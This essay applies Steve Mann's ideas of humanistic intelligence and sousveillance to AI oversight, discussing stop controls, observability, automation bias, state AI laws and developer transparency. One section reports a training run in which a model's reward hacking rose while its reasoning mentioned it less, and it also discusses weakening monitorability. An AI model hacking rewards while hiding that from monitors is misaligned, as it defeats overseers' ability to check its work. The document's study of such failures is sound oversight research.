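# Steve Mann's humanistic intelligence and sousveillance in the debate on AI oversight

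## What do humanistic intelligence and sousveillance mean?

Steve Mann is a Canadian engineer, a professor at the University of Toronto and a pioneer of wearable computing, the design of computers that people wear and leave running all day. Two of his ideas bear on AI oversight, the means by which people check, correct or stop AI systems and hold their developers to account. Humanistic intelligence (HI) is his name for the intelligence that arises when a person is part of the feedback loop of a computer process. Sousveillance, from the French for "below" and "to watch", is his word for ordinary people watching those who have power over them. Mann developed both ideas in work on cameras, eyeglasses and cities, so applying them to AI mostly means going beyond what he wrote.

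Mann studied engineering at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, where he worked on radar for spotting small icebergs, and received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1997. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Steve Mann* (2017), he describes much of his career as a series of firsts, claiming the first wearable computer, built in 1974 when he was 12, then high dynamic range photography, then the first smartwatch. The wearable computer claim depends on what counts as a computer, since Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon had built a concealed device for predicting roulette in 1961. In *Wearable Computing*, Mann (2001) made a narrower claim to the first covert image processor with its camera and display hidden in ordinary eyeglasses.

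The 1974 machine picked up sound and radio waves and displayed them on a row of 35 lamps. When Mann held a lamp in front of a surveillance camera, the lamp brightened, so sweeping it through a room traced the area the camera covered.

### Humanistic intelligence in a pair of glasses

The 2001 article has the clearest definition of HI. For Mann, HI arises when a computational process has a person inside its feedback loop, with person and computer "inextricably intertwined". The computer's output continuously changes what the person does, which changes the computer's input. Mann dislikes the phrase "human–computer interaction" because it implies that the two are separate. He describes the computer as a second brain with extra senses, and the person and computer as each using the other as a peripheral. The aim is to assist human intelligence instead of replacing it, which places HI in the tradition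 of intelligence augmentation associated with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart.

The term "humanistic intelligence" is older than the 2001 article. Although that article reads mostly as engineering, the politics was there early. *Humanistic Intelligence* (Mann, 1997) opened with a quotation about totalitarian governments, which keep their own affairs secret while watching everyone else.

His standard example is the EyeTap, a pair of camera glasses. A mirror diverts light on its way to the eye into a camera, a computer processes the image, and a small display sends the result to the eye. He calls the outcome a form of intelligence because the wearer's brain, rather than the software, works out what is important, with no conscious effort. People look longest at whatever interests them, so the camera collects its richest measurements of those parts of the scene.

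Mann gives HI three modes of operation. Constancy means that the glasses never fully shut down and that their inputs and outputs are always live. A calculator left on in a pocket does not meet this standard, because nobody can read it or press its keys there. A wearer who realises too late that a face was familiar could go back to video from before that moment, which a camera in a bag would not have captured. Augmentation assumes that the wearer is busy with something else, such as walking downstairs, and requires the glasses to add to the wearer's senses or intellect without distracting them.

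Mediation goes furthest, because the light passes through the computer and the glasses can alter or remove what the wearer sees. Mann calls this solitude and gives the example of replacing a billboard with something more useful. The system also provides privacy, which he defines as control over the information that leaves it. Family members, for example, might receive more information than strangers do. All of this requires that the wearer "owns, operates, and controls" the system, a condition Mann mentions almost in passing. Glasses that stream video to a manufacturer's servers could offer constancy and augmentation without meeting this condition.

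Six signal paths connect the wearer, the glasses and the surroundings. The table applies his definitions to the glasses.

| Attribute | Direction of the signal | In camera glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonopolizing | Surroundings to wearer | The wearer still sees the street, unlike someone in a virtual reality headset |
| Unrestrictive | Wearer to surroundings | The wearer can jog or climb stairs while entering text |
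| Observable | Glasses to wearer | The display stays in view, apart from blinks |
| Controllable | Wearer to glasses | The wearer can break into an automatic process and take over |
| Attentive | Surroundings to glasses | Cameras and microphones pick up what is going on nearby |
| Communicative | Glasses to surroundings | The wearer can send messages or pictures to other people |

In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, observability is how far someone can tell a system's internal state from its outputs, and controllability is how far someone can steer it through its inputs. Mann used the terms less technically in 2001. By "observable" he meant roughly that the wearer can always see the display, though the display may not explain why the software behaved as it did. "Controllable" was a stronger requirement, that the wearer be able to override automation at any time, for instance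 with a Halt button when a stray keypress starts opening 50 documents.

The definitions later changed. *Advancing Technology for Humanity and Earth (+Water+Air)* (Mann, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) defines an observable technology as one that people can sense and understand, which is a much stronger requirement than the earlier one. But it defines a controllable technology as one that "senses us in a way that serves us", dropping the override from the definition. This is a loss, since a machine can sense a person very well and still be impossible to stop. A standard for AI oversight based on HI should probably use the newer definition of "observable" and the older definition of "controllable".

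The wearer also has to learn to use an HI device, which Mann compares to a child taking years to learn to use its hands. He warns against interfaces so clever that they confuse people. However sophisticated the processing, the link between cause and effect should stay "clearly and continuously visible to the user". That requirement would be hard to meet with today's large neural networks.

In 2013 Mann wrote a conference paper, "Society of Intelligent Veillance", with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Mann repeated the paper's definition of HI in 2016 in *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)*. The definition begins with almost the same words as in 2001, then adds that once a wearable computer that embodies HI has intelligence that "matches our own biological brain", something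 much more powerful emerges, namely superhuman intelligence within a single "cyborg" being.

The 2001 text sets no minimum for the computer's own intelligence and gives the viewfinder of the camera glasses as a simple example of HI. The 2013 text adds a forecast that a person and a computer that already equals them will together surpass either one alone. The definition does not explain how this would happen, and a computer could instead be so capable that the wearer mostly slows it down. Mann described HI more modestly to the Computer History Museum as "human-in-the-loop AI". In debates on AI oversight, that phrase usually means that a person must approve, or can correct or stop, what an automated system does. This connects person and machine much less closely than the camera glasses do, where the eye and the camera share the same rays of light.

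### Watching from below

*Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) begins with the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building whose inmates never know whether anyone is watching and so behave as if someone always is. Sousveillance inverts this arrangement by giving individuals the tools to observe those in authority. The best-known case in the paper is George Holliday, a Los Angeles resident who videotaped police officers beating Rodney King. The tape led to a state trial in which the jury convicted none of the officers, but a federal jury later convicted two.

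Holliday happened to be there with a camera, but Mann and colleagues were more interested in planned acts, such as passengers photographing cab drivers or citizens photographing police officers at their doors. Mann and his students staged some of their own in shops. Mann and colleagues had little enthusiasm for the usual remedy, rules about how organisations may use their cameras. They argued that such rules leave the information with outside bodies over which the people on film have little power.

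The definition relies on knowing who is above whom. When neither party is above the other, as when one citizen watches another, the three call it coveillance. Many cases fall in between. A customer filming a shop assistant is watching an agent of the shop, but may also be filming someone with less money and less freedom to walk away.

Equiveillance is a condition of a society, which Mann, Havens and colleagues define in *Sousveillant Cities and Media* as the equilibrium between surveillance and sousveillance. They give no way of measuring it. For example, whether a city with ten thousand police cameras and a million residents carrying phones is in equilibrium depends on whether one measures the number of cameras, access to the recordings, or the power to punish people for what the recordings show.

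Mann insists that sousveillance does not mean opposing surveillance. In the interview with the Computer History Museum, he describes the two as axes of a compass, so a person can favour both, either or neither. Someone walking down a dark alley at night may be glad of both a wearable camera and one on the wall. He objects to "McVeillance", named after McDonald's, in which a business films its customers but forbids them to use their own cameras. In 2003, however, Mann and colleagues included neutralising surveillance among the purposes of sousveillance, so his position seems to have softened.

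Some accounts date the word "sousveillance" to 1998 and others to 2001. The earlier date may well come from confusion with "reflectionism", the tactic of turning an institution's own tools on it like a mirror, which Mann described in a 1998 article. Mann and colleagues cite his 1998 work for reflectionism, not for sousveillance, which they present as one form of reflectionism. The Oxford English Dictionary dates "sousveillance" to 2001, and Mann used it in the title of a 2002 article. The later date looks safer for the word, though the idea is a few years older.

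### One diagram for both ideas

In the 2016 version of the diagram of the six signal paths, Mann labels the controllable path "surveillance" and the observable path "sousveillance", while the 2001 version contains no form of the word "veillance". Surveillance here means the machine sensing the person, and sousveillance means the person sensing the machine. Mann argues that HI needs both because there is no feedback loop if either is missing.

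Mann says that "feedback delayed is feedback denied", and illustrates the broken loop with a faulty light switch and, in the Computer History Museum interview, with a video cable. Someone with three sockets on a computer and four on a television has 12 combinations to try. With the old analogue connectors, a flicker on the screen showed at once that a cable had made contact. An HDMI connection negotiates for a long time before any picture appears, so the user gives up on the right combination and tries a wrong one.

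This is an excellent example of poor observability but an odder one of missing sousveillance, because nobody at the other end of the cable has power over the user. Mann knows that he is using the word broadly. He told the museum that removing the first three letters of "surveillance" also removes the politics and leaves "veillance", which is plain sensing and can be measured. In the 2016 paper, Mann assigns each sensor a complex-valued function ψ. The quantity ∫ψψ* dt represents the probability that a camera or microphone will pick out a particular person, and it grows as that person approaches.

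But the diagram keeps the political prefixes, which can mislead readers. Surveillance is only an input in the diagram, whereas on the street it is a relation between people, one of whom may be able to fine, sack or arrest the other. "Balance" also changes its meaning. A device is balanced when both signals arrive in time for the loop to work, but a balanced society would need a fair division of information and of the power to act on it, which good engineering inside the device cannot create.

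Even if the camera glasses responded instantly and showed the wearer everything about the glasses' own state, so that all six paths worked, they would still film passers-by. Mann, Furness and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *All Reality* that cameras in such devices affect the privacy of people who do not use them. An employer could also make the glasses compulsory, and the police could demand the recordings.

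One of Mann's own stories shows, perhaps more clearly than he intended, that the feedback loop between a person and a machine can work perfectly while blinding everyone else's. He told the Computer History Museum that he once wore an infrared vision system that was dazzled by the infrared lamps on restaurant security cameras. The system automatically raised its output until he could see again, which turned the restaurant's monitors white. The theory joining humanistic intelligence and sousveillance still supports a narrower claim that is useful for AI: a machine that senses people closely and reveals little about itself is badly engineered, whatever one thinks of its politics.

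### From the police to machine intelligence

Mann's most direct statement about AI is in "Sousveillant Cities and Media", an undated essay he wrote with four co-authors, which a later paper of his lists under 2018. Mann and his colleagues argue that as machines take over the watching, the question of whether citizens may record the police expands to whether they have the right, and the responsibility, "to record (and understand) machines and machine intelligence". They describe humanistic intelligence as "machine learning done right".

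They make the case by comparing a bicycle with a car. A cyclist immediately feels how the bicycle responds, and can understand and repair it. Some modern cars record where their drivers go and how fast, and send that record to insurers and the police. The average driver, meanwhile, has little idea how the car works. Not everyone needs to understand such a machine, they write, but some people outside the manufacturer should, because a company has a conflict of interest when only it understands its product. This is the closest Mann comes to the current argument about outside scrutiny of AI developers.

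A right to record what an AI system does doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand it. Recording was more or less enough when George Holliday filmed police officers beating Rodney King, because viewers needed no training to see what was happening. With a neural network, a complete log of inputs and outputs may leave even a specialist unsure why the system acted as it did.

Parts of the essay read like draft regulation. Mann and colleagues want surveillance data to be open if anyone could use it against the people it covers. They would treat a ban on sousveillance as spoliation of evidence, the legal term for destroying or withholding it. They also want people to have direct access to computing systems, without going through the manufacturer's interfaces. To get it, they propose that high human intelligence be declared a disability that the law must accommodate. But opening surveillance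 data would make footage from every streetlight as available to a stalker as to a citizen checking up on the police.

In the 2024 paper, Mann and colleagues return from city-scale technology to eyewear, arguing for AI eyeglasses that warn building workers of unstable structures, guide surgeons and let clinicians monitor patients remotely. One co-author, Paul Travers, founded the smart-glasses maker Vuzix, whose products the paper names, and some passages sound promotional. The paper gives little attention to who receives the data, but it does observe that wearable technologies tend to be distributed and sousveillant, while city-scale ones tend to be centralised and surveillant. AI glasses that depend on a company's servers would break that pattern because they are wearable but centralised.

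Neither this paper nor the essay nor the 2017 interview discusses the risk of people losing control of advanced AI, or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Mann has said more about regulation, including the essay's proposals, but nearly all of it concerns access to information. According to the University of Toronto's *Mann argues for right to sousveillance in MIT Technology Review editorial*, he co-sponsored a New York bill, after experiencing McVeillance himself, to give personal sousveillance the same legal recognition as surveillance. The editorial itself defends access to the data of one's own senses as a basic human right. That right would protect someone wearing camera glasses in a shop, but it would not require an AI developer to show anyone how its system works.

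## Does a person in the feedback loop keep AI under human control?

A person can be in the feedback loop of an AI system without controlling it. A delivery driver who follows a navigation app is in a loop much like the one in Mann's definition of humanistic intelligence. The app's directions change where the driver goes, and the driver's position changes the next directions, but the app picks the route. The driver has control only if they can see what the app is doing and overrule it in time, without an employer penalising them for it.

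### Three designs compared

The most familiar design is human-in-the-loop approval, in which the AI system makes a proposal and a person accepts or rejects it. For example, a bank's software might recommend refusing a loan, and an employee approves the refusal. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which people often cite as the legal version of this design, requires something broader than approval.

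The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

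Article 14 requires advance approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, border and asylum authorities where the law treats it as disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

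Intelligence augmentation starts from the person instead. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart wanted technology to give "direct aid to an individual in comprehending complex situations". He began with how people already manage such situations, and observed that everything a person does in the world passes through limited senses and motor channels. He treated the person's tools, language, methods and training as one system, to be improved together. By the mid-1960s his laboratory in California was doing its daily work on software it had built. The spreadsheet is a good modern example, because it recalculates everything instantly but leaves the person to decide what to ask and what to do about the answer.

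In 2001 Mann compared HI with Engelbart's work. By Mann's account, Engelbart pictured a mainframe that many people would use together in a large amphitheatre, whereas Mann wanted to put the same kind of tool on the body. Moving it there changes the question of control more than he acknowledges. Camera glasses keep sensing, and can keep altering what the wearer sees, while a spreadsheet does nothing when its user is away.

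| Design | Who acts | What the person can see | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI, as in Mann's glasses | Wearer and computer together, all the time | The computer's output, and ideally how each cause leads to its effect | The wearer, at any moment |
| Human-in-the-loop approval | The AI system, once a person agrees | A proposal, perhaps with reasons | The approver beforehand, but afterwards only if there is also a stop control |
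| Intelligence augmentation | The person, using the computer | The work itself and the tool's results | The user, usually by putting the tool down |

In his interview with the Computer History Museum, Mann describes HI as human-in-the-loop AI. That description is too broad, because HI always has a human in the loop but most human-in-the-loop systems are not HI. The bank's software, for example, would still score every applicant if there were no approver. The wearer of the glasses is a working part of the system, because nobody else points them, and the intelligence that Mann describes would disappear if the wearer were removed.

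Mann's texts blur this distinction in two places. In 2001 he demanded an override, writing that the user of an automated process should be able to "break open the control loop and become part of the loop". This implies that the user was outside the loop until then, like someone supervising a machine under Article 14. The 2017 remark also comes just after a description of glasses whose machine learning adapts to the wearer, so that "you don't need to do anything, really", which leaves the wearer in the loop mostly as a source of data. In 2001 Mann had wanted a device that the user must also learn from.

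For human control, the useful part of humanistic intelligence is Mann's demand for both an override that always works and a visible link between cause and effect. Neither is much use without the other, as one of his artworks shows.

### The light switch

Mann's 2016 paper describes the "Digital Lightswitch", a single button that switches a light on and off. Mann added a random delay of 3 to 5 seconds and made the system lose about 10% of presses, choosing the settings to cause as much frustration as possible. People press once, see nothing happen and press again, often turning the light back off before it comes on. Mann calls such devices "machines of malice".

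Mann gives no calculation, but a short one shows how bad the switch is. A single press works with probability 0.9. Suppose the delay prompts a second press, and that the system loses presses independently of each other. The light ends up changed only if exactly one of the two presses registers:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Both presses register and cancel out with probability 0.81, and neither registers with probability 0.01. The second press therefore cuts the chance of success from 90% to 18%. After *n* presses the chance is (1 − (−0.8)ⁿ)/2, which is about 76% for three presses and 30% for four, and approaches 50% as the number of presses grows.

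A patient user does far better with the same hardware. Someone who waits five seconds after each press, and presses again only if nothing has happened, succeeds within two presses 99% of the time. So the lost presses do little harm by themselves. The delay causes most of the harm, because during it the user can't tell whether another press is needed. Even if no presses were lost, an impatient second press would cancel the first every time.

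The same thing can happen to someone supervising an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps on its own. Suppose an agent edits one file a second and the supervisor's view lags by four seconds. The supervisor sees a bad edit and sends "undo the last change". By the time the command arrives, the agent has made other edits, so the command undoes a later one that may have been fine. The supervisor could override the agent throughout and did so promptly, yet may have made things worse.

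Ordinary engineering can provide some of the remedies. A stop command should set a state instead of flipping one, so that pressing it twice still stops the agent. If each press still had a 10% chance of being lost, two hurried presses of a dedicated "off" button would work 99% of the time. Commands should refer to a particular action, not to whichever came last. The agent's software should also acknowledge a command at once, even if carrying it out takes longer. Article 14 requires a stop control and a safe state to stop in, but it sets no limit on how long stopping may take.

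These remedies fail when harm happens faster than a person can react. An agent that can send a payment in a tenth of a second will have sent it before anyone reads the request. The practical answer is probably to combine the designs, so that a person watches routine work continuously and the agent must pause for approval before doing anything irreversible. That pause is human-in-the-loop approval, which suggests that approval is worth keeping even for someone who prefers Mann's approach.

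### Seeing only part of the machine

A light switch has one thing to reveal, namely whether it registered the press. An AI system has a great deal more going on inside, and control theory gives an exact account of what an outsider can work out. Take a system with two internal variables, *x* and *h*, an operator's input *u*, and a gauge *y*:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)

h(t+1) = 1.1h(t)

y(t) = x(t)

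The gauge shows *x*. The other variable, *h*, grows by 10% at every step but never affects *x* or the gauge. If *h* starts at 1, it has passed 100 after 50 steps, but the operator has seen the same readings as if it had started at 0. An engineer would call this system unobservable, because two different internal states produce the same outputs however long the operator watches. In this example, the input doesn't reach *h*, so the operator also cannot steer it.

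A small change to the first equation fixes the problem of seeing:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.2h(t) + u(t)

Now the hidden variable affects the visible one, and an observer can recover it from two successive readings, since h(t) = (y(t+1) − 0.9y(t) − u(t))/0.2. But the observer must know the numbers 0.9 and 0.2. Nobody has the equivalent numbers for a large neural network in a form that a person could use, so the network's hidden state may leave traces in its behaviour that observers still cannot interpret.

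AI developers most often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. This partial output can be very informative, because a model may write down that it plans to cheat, but it may also leave out some of what influenced the answer. Training can also make the text less informative, as Google found.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training task without doing what the task intends. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the company's safety report's figures for the training run, which was small and did not feed into any production model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while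 features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise in telltale features means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone relying on the reasoning would have seen admitted hacks fall from 89 to 80 while the total rose. Anyone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the training had worked very well. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the rise in silent hacks.

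In Mann's terms, the penalty damaged the observable path while every display kept working. Applying his 2001 definition of "observable" would therefore not have revealed the problem. His demand that cause and effect stay visible rules out such damage in principle, but it includes no method for checking whether a written explanation gives the real cause.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This is looser than observability in control theory, but more useful here because it allows for degrees. In the institute's tests of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI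 Monitorability*).

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Even if the system shows its user everything relevant and stops when told to, the user still has to notice when something is wrong. Experiments on how well people do this have had mixed results at best.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI.

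The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the effect size is little guide to how current models would perform. The last finding, that adding a person lowered performance on tasks where the AI was the stronger partner, may still be relevant because there are more such tasks as models improve. However, the studies measured how well the team did the job, which is different from whether the person could control the AI. A pilot who makes the average landing slightly rougher may still be worth having in case the autopilot fails.

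Evidence that people miss AI errors is a problem for advocates of oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice.

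All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial was small and used written cases, but it is directly relevant to Article 14, which requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. If 20 hours of training did not stop doctors from following bad advice, a warning in an instruction manual is unlikely to do much. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between AI providers and the organisations that deploy their systems.

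### What close coupling can and cannot do

A defender of HI could reasonably object that most of these experiments ask people to approve finished advice from a system they barely know, whereas Mann expected users to spend years learning a device. Someone who has worn the same glasses for a decade would know their quirks and might sense an error before being able to explain it. An official who approves 200 recommendations a day doesn't learn the system in this way, especially if nobody reports back on which approvals were mistakes.

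Some evidence suggests that skill helps protect people from being misled by AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers gave the right assessment only 20% of the time, compared with 46% for the most experienced. But the most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, so the wrong suggestions badly misled even them. Their advantage also came from years of reading mammograms largely without AI, rather than from being coupled to it.

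Working closely with AI may erode the skills needed to oversee it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the live video. This is about as close as ordinary medicine gets to Mann's augmentation. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. Still, it suggests that people can get worse at noticing when a machine fails, which oversight requires, even as they get better at working with it, which is mostly what Mann's theory predicts.

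Scale is a separate difficulty, because Mann's loop joins one person to one computer, but a supervisor of AI agents may oversee dozens. If 50 agents each raise one consequential question every two minutes, the supervisor gets 1,500 questions an hour and has 2.4 seconds for each, less than the delay on Mann's light switch. Companies therefore use other machines for much of the monitoring. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to review the actions and written reasoning of another. The person then supervises the monitor and sees only what it passes on. This arrangement may be unavoidable, but it gives the person a much less direct role than the wearer has in the loop with Mann's glasses.

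HI also offers no protection when the user is the source of the harm. Mann designed it to empower the wearer, and its tests measure how well the device serves that person. An AI assistant that responds instantly, explains itself clearly and stops on command is a nearly perfect HI device, even if its user is a fraudster. Taken literally, the right to override automation at any time would include the right to override its safeguards. Article 14 is meant instead to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including those of people who never use the system, but it also relies on the overseer's good faith.

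Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, addresses the problem through rules for how models behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

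Microsoft's approach resembles humanistic intelligence mostly in name. Mann builds control into the device, with a Halt button that works whatever the software is doing, whereas Microsoft wants to train models to accept control. An agent that can find its way around restrictions probably needs both, because a stop control is of little use if the agent can evade it, and a trained willingness to stop is hard to verify when the model's output shows only part of its reasoning.

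The two also differ over whose control counts. A model that fails rather than break its rules will sometimes refuse its own user's requests. Mann's wearer owns the system and would have reason to resent this. Such refusals provide the protection against the fraudster that HI lacks, but they also give a good deal of power to whoever writes the rules, in this case the company that sells the model.

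## Can watching from below hold AI developers to account?

A company that writes its model's rules usually also runs most of the tests of whether the model follows them. This creates the conflict of interest that Mann and colleagues described, in which only the maker understands a product and no outsider can contradict the maker's claims about it.

Mann's example was the car. A car maker knows how its engine works and may hide a defect, but the developer of a large neural network often doesn't know why the network behaved as it did, so outsiders can't get the answer simply by making the developer disclose what it knows. The developer does, however, decide which tests to run, which results to publish and who else may examine the network, and its conflict of interest lies mostly in those choices.

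### Five performances in a shopping district

Mann's main evidence on how organisations react to being watched dates from 2001 and does not involve AI. That year, he and his students staged five performances in the streets, shops, restaurants and malls of a large English-Canadian city. Hundreds of people took part in or watched each one, according to the 2003 paper by Mann and colleagues.

In the first performance, the performer wore a projector that cast live pictures of passers-by and a web address onto the pavement. People took it for advertising and rarely minded. In the second, the performer hid the camera. People on the street looked for it and were apparently amused, but people objected more once the performer walked into malls and shops.

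The third performance added an ordinary camera that clicked and flashed every 19 seconds. Staff often objected, more or less strongly depending on the wearer's excuse. A wearer who refused to stop made the confrontation worse. If a contract supposedly required the pictures, the encounter stayed neutral, and if the wearer seemed unable to stop, for instance because screws held the device on, staff usually let it go. The objections disappeared when the wearer said loudly into a headset, to an imaginary boss, that people seemed to be objecting.

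For the fourth performance, performers first used hidden cameras to record staff answering questions about the dark domes on their ceilings. One employee said they were temperature sensors, and a record shop owner said they were light fixtures. The performers then returned wearing screens that played the recordings to staff. In the fifth performance, they wore domes themselves and had a matching glossy brochure. In one version, people walked into a shop with larger and larger domes until someone complained.

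Objections were stronger in places with more surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewellers. Some managers pretended to be clerks and told the performers to ask the manager for permission. Managers blamed head office for the cameras, and head offices blamed their insurers.

The paper is weak as social science. The performances took place in one city, the people who staged the encounters also interpreted them, and the paper has no control group and gives no counts of who objected. Casinos also have reasons to dislike photography that are unrelated to their own cameras, such as preventing cheating and protecting customers' privacy.

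If the pattern is real, it is uncomfortable for Mann, because watching from below worked best when it looked like watching from above. Staff tolerated the camera when it seemed to belong to some other organisation. Similarly, an auditor with a regulator's letter would probably get further with an AI developer than a curious user would, regardless of what either knew about AI.

### Regulation as a pacifier

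Mann and colleagues nevertheless distrusted regulators, calling privacy regulation "as much pacifier as solution" because it leaves outside agents in control of the information. They had in mind an American Civil Liberties Union proposal for binding rules on when cameras could run, how long operators could keep the images and who could see them.

The performers could record what staff told them about the ceiling domes, but they couldn't make the shop reveal what was inside. A law can compel an answer and punish a false one. This legal power matters more for an AI developer than for a shop, because a visitor to a data centre would see nothing useful.

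California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some support to both sides. The law requires the largest developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. They must also send the office regular summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, which bystanders cannot observe.

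But California's public records law doesn't cover those summaries or the incident reports, and developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets. The public gets an annual report with anonymised totals. Most of the information goes from the company to a state agency and no further, which is the kind of arrangement the 2003 paper criticised. SB 53 does allow a little watching from below, because members of the public can report incidents to the same office.

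New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is closer to what Mann's argument demands because it requires auditors, who are outsiders whose job is to understand what they audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How much good the audits do will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on how much of their findings anyone else can read.

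### Who watches, and whether the developer can refuse

Mann never sorted the ways of scrutinising AI developers. The table does so using his distinction between above and below.

| Means of scrutiny | Who watches | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models | The developer itself | Mostly yes, except where a law sets the contents |
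| State reporting duties (SB 53, RAISE) | A state agency, from above | No, but the developer writes the reports |
| Independent audits (SB 315, from 2028) | An auditor under state law, from above | No |
| Staff whistleblowing | Employees, from below | No, but it can make speaking out expensive |
| Independent user testing | Customers and researchers, from below | Partly, since it can close accounts and keep models internal |
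| Public incident databases | Anyone who submits a report, from below | It can't stop the reports, but it needn't explain anything |

AI developers' self-disclosure has worsened, at least on the best available measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about their flagship models and how they build them. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

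The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added new companies, which explains part of the fall, but disclosure also declined. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and then stopped. Six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, had no transparency report of their own in the exercise, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

System cards usually contain many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a reader can't tell whether a good score partly reflects answers the model had already seen.

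Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency. Customers may also have some influence. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest on the data, labour and computing that go into a model. A corporate buyer can withhold a contract until it gets answers, which someone with a $20 subscription can't do.

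Employees can see things that system cards leave out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years, warning that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he gave up his equity to leave and said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached 100 million people.

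Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Critics rarely get such confirmation from inside a company. Still, a general warning is hard to check or act on without records showing which precautions a company skipped.

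SB 53 would have done little to protect posts like Coxon's. Its whistleblower section protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but not when they tell the public. The law therefore favours disclosures that go upwards, to someone with the power to investigate, over those that ordinary people can read.

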